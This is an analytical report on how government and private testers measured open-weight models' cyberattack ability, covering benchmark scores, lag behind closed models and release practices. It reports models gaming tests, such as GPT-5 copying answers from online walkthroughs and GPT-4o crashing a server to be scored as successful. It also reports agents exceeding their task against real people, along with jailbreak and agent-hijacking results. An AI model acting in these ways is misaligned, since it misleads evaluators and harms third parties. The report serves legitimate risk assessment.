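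DeepSeek's own benchmarks had put V4 Pro roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. On CAISI's tests, it performed more like the older GPT-5. The model did noticeably worse on several benchmarks that DeepSeek hadn't featured in its technical report, including the hacking benchmark.

GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June 2026, and Z.ai had published no hacking results of its own for it. CAISI (2026) completed its assessment on 8 July and released it nine days later. The full assessment gives these scores, with standard errors where CAISI reported them:

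| Model | ExploitBench (% of flags) | CTF-Archive-Diamond (% solved) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2 ± 1.1 | 65.6 ± 2.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 70.5 ± 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 48.4 ± 3.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 39.3 ± 2.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Not reported | 32 (imputed) |

CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released. This is uncertain because the table compares it with only one other open-weight model, on one benchmark, using an imputed score. If the conclusion is right, the release increased the marginal risk from anyone who needs a model they can download, even though several closed models were much stronger.

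ExploitBench awards flags for partial progress, so GLM-5.2's score of 21.4 doesn't mean that it produced a working attack for 21.4% of the flaws. *ExploitBench* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, found that different models stall at different stages. An earlier GLM model and models from Moonshot and MiniMax usually failed to advance from the fourth tier of capability to the third. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 could make that step but tended to stall at the next. Mythos Preview almost always made both steps, and then reached the top tier in about 18 of 21 cases.

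NIST reports that in the later UK and US test, Kimi K3 captured 32% of the flags but didn't achieve arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, on any of the 41 flaws. GLM-5.2 scored lower, so most of its flags were probably for crashes and partial control. The same account gives GLM-5.2's score as 24%, 2.6 points higher than in CAISI's own report, without explaining the change. A difference of two or three points on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that one model is more capable than another.

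### Putting every model on one scale

CAISI also combines results from different benchmarks into a single score. It uses a simple form of item response theory, a method that exam designers developed to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of questions together. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

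CAISI estimates models' abilities and tasks' difficulties by finding the values that best fit a large grid of successes and failures. A model has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. For the overall scale in the V4 Pro evaluation, CAISI used 16 benchmarks and 35 models. The method lets it compare models that took partly different tests and estimate a score for tasks a model never attempted.

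CAISI then stretches the scale so that a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. On this scale V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260, a gap of 460 points, so GPT-5.5's odds on any task should be

10^(460/400) ≈ 14.1

times as high. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1, GPT-5.5's are 14.1, and GPT-5.5 should succeed 14.1/15.1 ≈ 93% of the time. On a task that V4 Pro solves only 5% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 43% of the time.

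The scores of 800 and 1260 give equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, so the 93% is a prediction for tasks across all five areas, not for hacking alone. For GLM-5.2, CAISI fitted a separate scale using only hacking benchmarks, and put the model close to Opus 4.6.

CAISI gives each of the two scores a 95% margin of error of 28 points. If the errors are independent, the gap could be between about 420 and 500 points, and the 93% could be between 92% and 95%. But that range assumes that the formula is right, and in particular that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally well.

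*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) tested this assumption on eight safety benchmarks, and the data rejected it on all eight. Some tasks distinguished between models about ten times as sharply as others in the same benchmark. The paper therefore adds a discrimination parameter aⱼ for each task:

pᵢⱼ = σ(aⱼ(θᵢ − δⱼ))

This is CAISI's formula when a = 1. For a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, the predicted success rate for GPT-5.5 is 93% with a = 1, 69% with a = 0.3, and above 99.9% with a = 3. The eight benchmarks measured whether models respond safely to prompts, so hacking tasks may vary less or more than those did. But a single gap in points can't predict success on a particular attack as precisely as the margins suggest.

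A more complicated formula could add a lot of noise, because it would have to estimate from only 35 models how sharply each of several hundred tasks separates strong models from weak ones. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that these methods were designed for exams taken by many people, whereas AI benchmarks have few models and a great many tasks. CAISI chose the simpler version for its simplicity and because it predicted results well, which is reasonable for ranking models. The assumption behind it matters more for V4 Pro's hacking score, because CAISI used the same approach to fill in the missing results.

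### Refusing the question but writing the exploit

In September 2025, CAISI tested models' safeguards by sending them openly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get past a model's refusals. R1-0528, which CAISI considered DeepSeek's most secure model, responded to 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the US models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* describes requests for help with phishing and malware, among other things.

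The result matters to a company deciding whether to offer R1-0528 to customers, but it is much less informative about the danger of releasing the weights, because refusals are easy to remove.

CAISI gave GLM-5.2 two kinds of test, with opposite results. In one, CAISI sent the model 30 requests with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose, such as developing an attack or evading common defences. It sent each request first without a jailbreak and then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests in both cases, and the jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed.

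The other test used ten ExploitBench tasks, in which the model has up to 300 messages to build an exploit for V8. GLM-5.2 never refused. The ExploitBench prompt names V8 as the target and sets a technical goal, but doesn't mention a victim or a crime. A security researcher might ask for the same thing, so it is hard to train a model to refuse the attacker and help the researcher. An attacker may also not need a jailbreak or an altered copy of the model if they leave out what the exploit is for.

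CAISI reports both results and describes them as a lower bound on misuse because it tried only prompting. The refusal rate for the 30 questions would, on its own, give a misleading impression of GLM-5.2's safeguards.

The DeepSeek evaluation also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as an email. Agents based on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those based on leading US models to follow such instructions. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware. These tests measure a danger to people who use the model, not how well it would serve someone who wants to hack others.

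### Finding the answers online

In late 2025 two CAISI researchers, Hamin and Edelman, described searching the logs of past tests for cheating. They defined cheating as solving a task by exploiting a gap between what the task was meant to measure and how it was set up. A language model flagged suspicious logs, and people checked each apparent success. Hamin and Edelman found cheated solutions in 0.3% of Cybench logs and 4.8% of CVE-Bench logs, but the search may have missed some.

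On Cybench, models found the answers to old challenges on the internet. CAISI's fuller account lists three such cases for GPT-5 and one for o3. In one, GPT-5 downloaded a walkthrough, searched it for the format of the hidden string, and submitted the match. Models also often tried to guess the string, but never succeeded.

The cheating on CVE-Bench was cruder. In one task, GPT-4o had to exploit a particular flaw to trap a server in an endless loop. Instead, it flooded the server with random data until the server stopped responding, and the scoring software counted this as a success. Crashing the server might be enough for a real attacker, but it doesn't show that the model could exploit the flaw.

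All the models CAISI names as having cheated successfully on these two benchmarks are American, so the cheating may have exaggerated the US lead. The effect on Cybench was small. If GPT-5 had five attempts at each of the 40 tasks, three cheated solutions would have added 1.5 points to its 33.5-point lead over V3.1. CAISI doesn't appear to have removed these solutions, since GPT-5's score in the December table rounds to the 74% TechRepublic reported from the September evaluation.

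Cheating could have affected CVE-Bench scores more, because several models found loopholes in the same three tasks. If Opus 4 solved all three only by cheating, excluding those tasks would lower its score by 20 points and cut its lead over V3.1 from 30 points to 10. But GPT-5 scored almost as high as Opus 4, and CAISI doesn't name GPT-5 among the models that cheated on CVE-Bench, so the US lead there doesn't depend on Opus 4's result.

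Hamin and Edelman recommended that testers review their logs, close the loopholes and state in the prompt what is allowed. The developers of CVE-Bench had already released a corrected version, and CAISI planned to adopt the changes. The same risk applies to CTF-Archive-Diamond, since people often publish solutions to old CTF challenges. CAISI doesn't say in its V4 Pro or GLM-5.2 reports whether the models could search the internet for those solutions, or whether it checked the logs for cheating.

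### What more effort could add

CAISI didn't fine-tune any of these models for hacking or test versions with their refusals removed. Removing refusals would probably have made little difference to GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench, because the model didn't refuse. Training it on successful exploits might have raised its score, as similar training did for the smaller models in Zhuo and colleagues' study.

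Better scaffolds and larger budgets could also help. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark, tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in prompts, scaffolds and token budgets. On mathematics, GLM-5.2 scored 5% to 10% lower without the prompt format that Z.ai recommends. Prompts could matter at least as much across 300 messages of exploit development.

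The evaluations are therefore better for comparing models than for measuring the most each could do for an attacker. Even the comparison could change with more elicitation, because tools and retries don't help every model equally, as Google's Naptime results showed.

CAISI also tested the models without human participants, so it didn't measure uplift. A model that solves a third of difficult CTF challenges alone might help a professional solve many of the others. In Yu and colleagues' later trial, most participants working with an open-weight model got further into the network than the model did alone.

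### "American AI dominates"

The Commerce Department, which oversees CAISI, presented the first DeepSeek evaluation as a national victory. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it was clear that "American AI dominates" and called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI was more cautious in the evaluation. According to MeriTalk, it described its findings as preliminary, said its measurement methods had known limitations, and stated that including a model didn't imply that it was superior to any other.

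Lutnick's framing is a reason to examine the methods closely, but it doesn't show that the scores are wrong. CAISI also published results that don't fit that framing. It found that V4 Pro was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, and that GLM-5.2 withstood every publicly known hijacking attack CAISI tried.

Comparing US and Chinese models is a poor way to judge the risks of open weights. In CAISI's results, the best open-weight model on Cybench in 2025 was American. An attacker choosing a model to download has no reason to care which country it came from, and a US lead in closed models doesn't make open-weight models less useful to attackers.

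A commenter on the forum Hacker News, ollin, made a more specific criticism of the V4 Pro evaluation, pointing out that two of the benchmarks with the largest gaps, CTF-Archive-Diamond and PortBench, were CAISI's own private tests. One reading was that DeepSeek had tuned its model for public tests and did worse on unfamiliar ones. A less charitable reading was that US models do best on tests that only the US government can run. The commenter also warned that a tester can skew the results by overlooking set-up faults for some models more than others.

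The commenter was right about PortBench, a software engineering test that CAISI hasn't published, but largely wrong about CTF-Archive-Diamond. CAISI's V4 Pro page lists only PortBench and part of an abstract reasoning benchmark as held out from the public, and its GLM-5.2 report calls the CTF benchmark public. The challenges come from pwn.college's *CTF Archive*, an open-source collection. *CTF Archive* (2025) explains that its creators built the collection partly because old challenges are so hard to get running again.

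Outsiders can't repeat CAISI's test exactly because neither of its reports lists the 285 challenges it selected. Publishing that list, along with the prompts and the logs of each attempt, would let other researchers check the scores and see how many challenges V4 Pro attempted.

The hacking result doesn't support either of the commenter's readings very well, because the challenges are public. People outside the US government can run the underlying challenges, and a low score on public material isn't evidence that DeepSeek tuned its model to public tests in general. The objection is stronger for CVE-Bench, where CAISI used private tasks in 2025, and for the 30 malicious requests in its safeguard test. Keeping those private stops developers from training on them, but readers then have to trust CAISI's scoring.

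CAISI's main reply to the charge of bias is that it committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't have picked the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. It also gave every model the same scaffold and token limits on a given benchmark. Committing in advance prevents a tester from selecting benchmarks by their results, but the tester could still choose ones it expects to favour some models, or spend more time fixing problems with one model than with another.

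The best check on CAISI's results is to compare them with results from other methods. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro on its own hacking tasks and also found them behind the leading closed models. Barry, writing for the research group Epoch AI, reached the same conclusion about the newer GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. These findings make it unlikely that CAISI's choice of tests created the gap, but they don't establish its size.

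## Simulated network attacks and the lag behind closed models

CAISI's benchmarks consist of separate tasks, such as finding one hidden string or exploiting one flaw. Breaking into a company takes a chain of such tasks, and getting stuck on any of them can end the attack. AISI tests whether a model can complete the chain using simulated networks called cyber ranges. In July 2026 it published an estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones, based on results from a range called "The Last Ones". Later that month AISI and CAISI used the same range to test Kimi K3, days before Moonshot published the weights.

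### A 32-step attack

The Last Ones simulates a company network with about 20 machines on four subnets, or separate sections. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the 32-step attack. The model starts with access to the network, so it doesn't have to trick an employee or break in from outside. It works alone and can process up to 100 million tokens per run.

The steps form a chain, so a model that can't get past step 12 scores 11, even if it could have done every later step. AISI also cautions that a stall alone doesn't show whether the model lacked the hacking skill for that step or lost track of what it was doing in a long task.

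The range is easier than a well-defended network because it has no active defenders or defensive software, the model is not penalized for setting off alerts, and the designers built in a route through it. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, in a test AISI reported in April 2026.

### GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro

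AISI's July study tested two models whose weights were already public, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each model made ten runs of The Last Ones and attempted 70 short hacking tasks five times each, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI sorts these tasks by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background and little security knowledge, 25 need one to three years in security, 19 need three to ten years, and eight need more than ten.

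On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier. V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. GLM-5.2 matched the two closed models at all four difficulty levels, though the hardest level had only eight tasks, too few to say much about it. When AISI used its full set of 96 tasks and allowed 50 million tokens per task, the open models still matched the same closed ones.

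On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Overall it got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been among the best closed models for hacking.

AISI summarised the lag as four to seven months, based on two separate results for GLM-5.2: four months on short tasks and seven on the cyber range. V4 Pro's lag on the cyber range must have been longer than seven months, since it trailed a seven-month-old model that was itself behind the best. AISI treats the cyber range result as weaker evidence because it has many more short tasks than ranges.

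The lag had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI measured this lag in internal tests, so outsiders can't check how much of the narrowing comes from better models and how much from different tests. The newer figure also depends on only two models. AISI didn't tune its set-up for either, and thinks it probably underestimated their ability slightly.

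### What a run costs

A full run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with V4 Pro. The V4 Pro figure is so low, even though DeepSeek charges $3.48 per million output tokens, probably because nearly all the tokens in a long run are history that the model rereads, for which developers charge very little. AISI calculated these costs from the developers' advertised prices but ran the open models elsewhere, so an attacker's actual costs could differ.

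One run with Opus costs about as much as 71 with V4 Pro, but all 71 may stall at the same step. AISI also compared costs on the short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4 Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. These comparisons leave out the harder tasks, which the cheaper model might fail however often it tried.

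Firefox's source code is public, so anyone can read a security fix before the update containing it reaches users. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The victim would have to click only once. The price is far higher than that of a run on The Last Ones, but a small criminal group could still afford it.

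### Kimi K3, tested before its weights came out

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment on 23 July, before the weights were released. They ran only some of their hacking tests because of how K3 was hosted, and reported results from The Last Ones and ExploitBench.

NIST, which hosts the assessment, gives rounded ExploitBench scores. The more exact scores below come from *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

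| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Best US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Runs that completed The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | Not reported | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| ExploitBench flaws with full code execution | 0 of 41 | Not reported | 20 of 41 on average |

Full code execution means the attacker can run any code on the target. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting either test. As in CAISI's earlier tests, the US models ran with their outer safeguards switched off.

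K3's average of 17 steps over ten runs includes the one run in which it completed all 32, so the other nine must have averaged about 15. The size of the gap on ExploitBench depends on which closed models were chosen for comparison, and the assessment doesn't name them. The best score in CAISI's GLM-5.2 report, finished two weeks earlier, was 57.2%, well below the 76.2% average K3 was compared with.

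The one complete run is the most worrying result. NIST concludes that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. NIST lists four models that had completed The Last Ones in earlier tests, all closed.

K3 also did better on both tests than GLM-5.2, which CAISI had judged probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out. By the marginal standard, then, releasing K3 gave attackers a more capable model to download. Shen's article and the assessment both lead instead with K3's lag behind US closed models.

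### One success in ten

Ten runs can't measure a success rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval for one success in ten starts at the rate that would produce at least one success only 2.5% of the time:

1 − (1 − p)^10 = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.3%

It ends at the rate that would produce no more than one success only 2.5% of the time:

(1 − p)^10 + 10p(1 − p)^9 = 0.025, so p ≈ 45%

At the low end, an attacker would need about 400 runs for each success, and at the high end only about two. The assessment doesn't give the price of a K3 run. If it cost $46, as a GLM-5.2 run did, a successful attack on this network would cost more than $18,000 at the low end, about $100 at the high end, and $460 at a true rate of one in ten.

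The same uncertainty affects comparisons between models. For a closed model that succeeded in six of ten runs, the interval runs from about 26% to 88%, which overlaps K3's. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least as large as one success against six would occur by chance about 6% of the time. A model with a true success rate of 10% would fail all ten runs in 35% of such tests, so ten failures don't prove that a weaker model can't complete the range.

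The average number of steps is more informative because every run contributes to it, but the assessment doesn't report how much K3's ten runs varied. K3's six-step lead over GLM-5.2 would be convincing if most of its runs ended near step 17, and less so if a few long runs raised the average.

K3 achieved full code execution on none of the 41 flaws, but the 95% interval for its success rate runs up to about 9%. All 41 flaws are also in Chrome's V8 engine. K3 solved a third of the tasks in Moonshot's own exploit test, so it could write complete exploits for some other real software when given a hint.

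### The release went ahead on schedule

Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July, the last day of the period it had announced, as Lv (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. Willison (2026) gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. Defenders had four days' notice, and the test results didn't delay the release. The assessment made no recommendation about publishing the weights and set no maximum acceptable score, so it's hard to say what result would have changed the plan.

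AISI planned to test K3 more fully once the weights were out, on the same basis as GLM-5.2, but its testing was soon interrupted. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes an incident, first reported in August, in which AI agents with internet access went beyond their task during a hacking test and acted against real people. In response, AISI paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October. The pause may have delayed its work on K3.

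A fuller test would still be useful. The joint assessment didn't include the 70 short tasks, and it based its overall estimate of K3's hacking ability on ExploitBench alone, so the margin of error was wider than for other models. Testers with the weights could also try malicious fine-tuning, which that assessment doesn't mention.

### Why estimates of the lag disagree

Estimates by several groups of how far open-weight models lag behind closed models range from about two months to about eight, partly because the groups measure different things.

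Barry, for Epoch AI, put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models on an index that combines hacking benchmarks. CAISI's evaluation put V4 Pro about eight months behind across all five areas it tested, including mathematics and science. On Epoch AI's index of general ability, the lag has averaged four months since January 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used another general index and measured the lag as the number of days since a public closed model first reached the same score.

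| Source | Open-weight model | Ability measured | Lag | Counted to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months | Release |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Almost 7 months | Release |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 months | Release |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five areas, including hacking | About 8 months | Release |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking benchmarks | 6–7 months | October 2026 |
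| Raschka | Kimi K3 | General ability | 95 days | Release of weights |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 64 days | Release of weights |

V4 Pro's measured lag behind closed models depends on the tests used. It was five months on AISI's short tasks, more than seven on The Last Ones, and about eight across CAISI's five areas. These figures can all be right, because a model can catch up on short exercises while still struggling with long attacks or unfamiliar science problems.

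The measured lag also depends on the end date used. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Epoch's figure of six to seven months measures the lag up to October 2026, but GLM-5.3 was already out in September, so its lag at release was somewhat shorter. The figure therefore isn't evidence that the gap has widened since AISI's study. The lag also depends on what counts as "release". Measuring to K3's launch as a service instead of to the release of its weights would reduce its lag from 95 days to 84.

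Months are also an uneven measure of ability, because closed models don't improve at a steady rate. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, list the scores behind Epoch's hacking estimate. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, from March) and GPT-5.5 (162, from April). Mythos Preview, also from April, scored 165. An open-weight model could therefore have scored five points higher than GLM-5.3 and still been about six months behind. By October the best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests, and an error of a few points could change which month a model is matched to.

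AISI's figures are the most useful of these for decisions about hacking risk because they cover only hacking and measure the lag up to release. General indexes may understate the lag. Epoch estimates a longer lag for hacking than for general ability, although one estimate is an average over many months and the other describes a single model in October.

### Closed models on a harder range

After Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, AISI built harder ranges. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. It simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. Its designers followed many standard defensive practices and did not deliberately add a way in. The model started without a password and had to gain administrator control of the Windows machines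 in the research part of the network.

AISI published the results on 1 December 2026. OpenAI's closed GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The two Astra models devised new attack techniques and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen in its earlier ranges.

Zorz (2026) reported in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's typical run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50, roughly the price of one GLM-5.2 run on The Last Ones that stalled.

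Several conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their hacking safeguards, so members of the public couldn't expect the same help. The network had automatic protection on its machines but no security team watching for intruders, and one important Windows defence was off for technical reasons. A fault in the router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. Zorz adds that the network was small and ran entirely on the company's own premises, which is unusual now that most organisations rely on cloud services. The result is still a large advance on AISI's best result in April, which was on a network deliberately made easy to attack.

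### Why a past lag doesn't give a date

AISI warned in July that its four-to-seven-month lag did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. The same caution applies to adding that lag to November 2026, when GPT-6.2 Astra came out, to predict that an open-weight model will solve Zero Energy between March and June 2027.

A lag can be measured only after an open-weight model has caught up, so the figures leave out abilities that no open model has matched, and these may be the ones that take longest. K3 completed The Last Ones about three months after AISI reported that Mythos Preview had done so, though K3 completed the range only occasionally. On Epoch's hacking index, which measures broader skill, no open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview after six months.

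A small improvement in reliability at each step can also greatly raise a model's chance of completing a long attack. In a 32-step attack where every step is equally hard, a model with a 93% chance of success at each step would complete the whole attack about 10% of the time (0.93^32 ≈ 0.10). At 98.4% per step, it would succeed about 60% of the time. Real steps vary in difficulty, but ordinary progress in an open-weight model could still produce a sudden jump in its success on a range, sooner or later than the average lag implies.

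Developers' decisions also affect the date. Moonshot removed hacking data from K3.1 Pro, and another developer might delay publishing its weights or never publish them. Attackers, however, may get more out of a released model than AISI did with its standard set-up. The lag is counted from a closed model's public release, but its developer may have had the ability in private for months before then.

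AISI could directly measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones on Zero Energy by running the leading open-weight models on it. Its December results cover only OpenAI's models, though AISI expects to test other developers' models.

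## The published record and what the rules require

AISI and CAISI published their test of Kimi K3 four days before its weights came out. For other major open releases, outsiders usually had to rely on the developer for information about hacking ability before the weights were public. Some developers published detailed tests, but Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 without any hacking test results. Of the rules described below, only the EU's come close to requiring a hacking test before release.

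### What each developer published

The table sorts developers' release documents into four groups. "Capability test" means the developer reported results from trying to get the model to hack. "Refusal test only" means the developer counted how often the model declined harmful requests. "General statement" means the developer claimed to have considered or tested hacking but gave no results. "Nothing found" means the release included no published hacking results or statement, though the developer may have run tests without publishing them.

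The last column counts the days from the release of the weights to CAISI's first published result.

| Model | Weights public | Developer's documents | First CAISI result | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | 23 July 2024 | Capability test | None found | – |
| DeepSeek R1 | 20 January 2025 | Unclassified | 30 September 2025 | 253 |
| Llama 4 | 5 April 2025 | General statement | None found | – |
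| gpt-oss-120b | 5 August 2025 | Capability test | 30 September 2025 | 56 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 21 August 2025 | Unclassified | 30 September 2025 | 40 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | Unclassified | December 2025 | 25–55 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 April 2026 | Unclassified | 1 May 2026 | 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | Nothing found | 17 July 2026 | 31 |
| Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 | Unclassified | 23 July 2026, with AISI | −4 |
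| GLM-5.3 | 25 August 2026 | Capability test | 17 September 2026 | 23 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | Capability test | None by early December | – |

"Unclassified" does not mean that the developer published nothing. The table also omits recent Qwen, Mistral, Gemma and Nemotron models, so it supports no conclusion about their developers either.

The entry for GLM-5.2 is based on an assessment by CAISI, which looked for Z.ai's own results on hacking, safeguards or resistance to hijacking and found none. About two months later, when anyone could already download GLM-5.2's weights, Z.ai published hacking scores for the model as a comparison for its next one.

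Capability tests vary greatly in quality. Meta tested Llama 3 with little elicitation, while OpenAI trained a copy of gpt-oss to attack. The developers also gave different amounts of notice. Meta and OpenAI published their results the day they released the weights, so outsiders had no time to object. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3's scores 11 days before release, and Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro's 12 days before.

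### Government tests are getting faster

R1 came out six months before the July 2025 policy that directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, so its 253-day gap doesn't mean that the test was slow. V3.1 was newer when CAISI tested both models, so the gap was only 40 days. CAISI then evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking in the month of its release and published its V4 Pro results within about a week. It took 22 days to complete its assessment of GLM-5.2.

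Even in three weeks, a popular model can be downloaded many times. Z.ai's download page, *GLM-5.3*, shows 410,074 downloads in one month, three fine-tuned versions and 37 compressed ones. At that rate, the model would have had about 314,000 downloads in the 23 days before CAISI's assessment. Many downloads are automated or repeated, so the number of people who downloaded it is smaller.

Kimi K3 was the exception because Moonshot offered it as a service 11 days before releasing the weights, which made a partial pre-release test possible.

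### When a hacking score is a selling point

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and planned to hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company would use the time to test and strengthen its controls. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that a Concordia AI researcher considered Z.ai the first Chinese lab to publicly justify such a delay on safety grounds. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the weights came out on 25 August, about three days early.

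Z.ai's download page lists the hacking scores beside the coding scores, as achievements rather than dangers. Advertising the scores gives the developer a reason to try for the highest score it can get, whereas a company arguing that its model is safe benefits from a low score and has little incentive to try harder. But advertising also gives the developer a reason to choose flattering tests, and Z.ai's three hacking benchmarks give different impressions.

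On CyberGym, which tests how well models find known flaws in real software, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, ahead of the closed Claude Fable 5 at 83.8%. That lead is about 11 of 1,507 tasks and could easily be due to chance. On ExploitGym, an 869-task test of writing exploits with a six-hour limit per task, GLM-5.3 solved 130 tasks, compared with 247 for Fable 5 and 293 for GPT-5.6 Sol. "Nearly as good" therefore fairly describes GLM-5.3's skill at finding flaws but not at exploiting them.

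GLM-5.3's lead over other open-weight models on ExploitGym also depends partly on its speed. With a two-hour limit, it solved 105 tasks and Kimi K3 solved 36. But Z.ai measured time using assumed speeds of 115 tokens per second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for K3, so K3 could generate only about a third as much text. With a six-hour limit, K3 could generate roughly as much as GLM-5.3 could in two hours, and it solved 70 tasks. For a similar amount of text, GLM-5.3 solved about 1.5 times as many tasks as K3, compared with nearly three times as many when both had two hours.

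Z.ai describes this skill as "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected as the company scaled up post-training. But Axios reported that Z.ai had specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by having it practise in controlled environments. Both accounts can be true if the practice worked better than planned. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, so an earlier test of that base would have revealed little about the final model.

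The page includes no refusal or safeguard results. Anthropic tested the safeguards after the weights were public and reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) that simple techniques bypassed them between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells a competing closed model, so the comparison warrants caution, but the bypass rates suggest that the delay did not produce safeguards strong enough to stop even casual misuse.

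Other developers disagreed about how worrying the release was. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned on 17 August that open-weight models with leading hacking skills would probably speed up attacks significantly. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, answered that early tests of other open models were less alarming, since Kimi K3 had not achieved full code execution on any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws. That was reasonable evidence about K3 but a poor guide to GLM-5.3, which later achieved full code execution on seven of the same flaws in a Japanese government test.

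### Outside testers

Private testers were often quicker than governments. Within about nine days of GLM-5.2's release, the companies Graphistry and Semgrep had found it comparable to leading US models at investigating security incidents and discovering vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). CAISI later found it well behind closed models of the same generation. These results don't necessarily conflict, because CAISI's tests required the model to produce exploits and recover hidden strings, while investigating incidents is largely defensive work and discovering a vulnerability is only the first step in exploiting it.

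SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, also tested GLM-5.2 and found it a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive tasks. Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it, so the test is stronger evidence about refusals than about the gap in hacking skill. GLM-5.2 had also refused nothing in CAISI's exploit-writing test, though it turned down most of CAISI's openly malicious requests.

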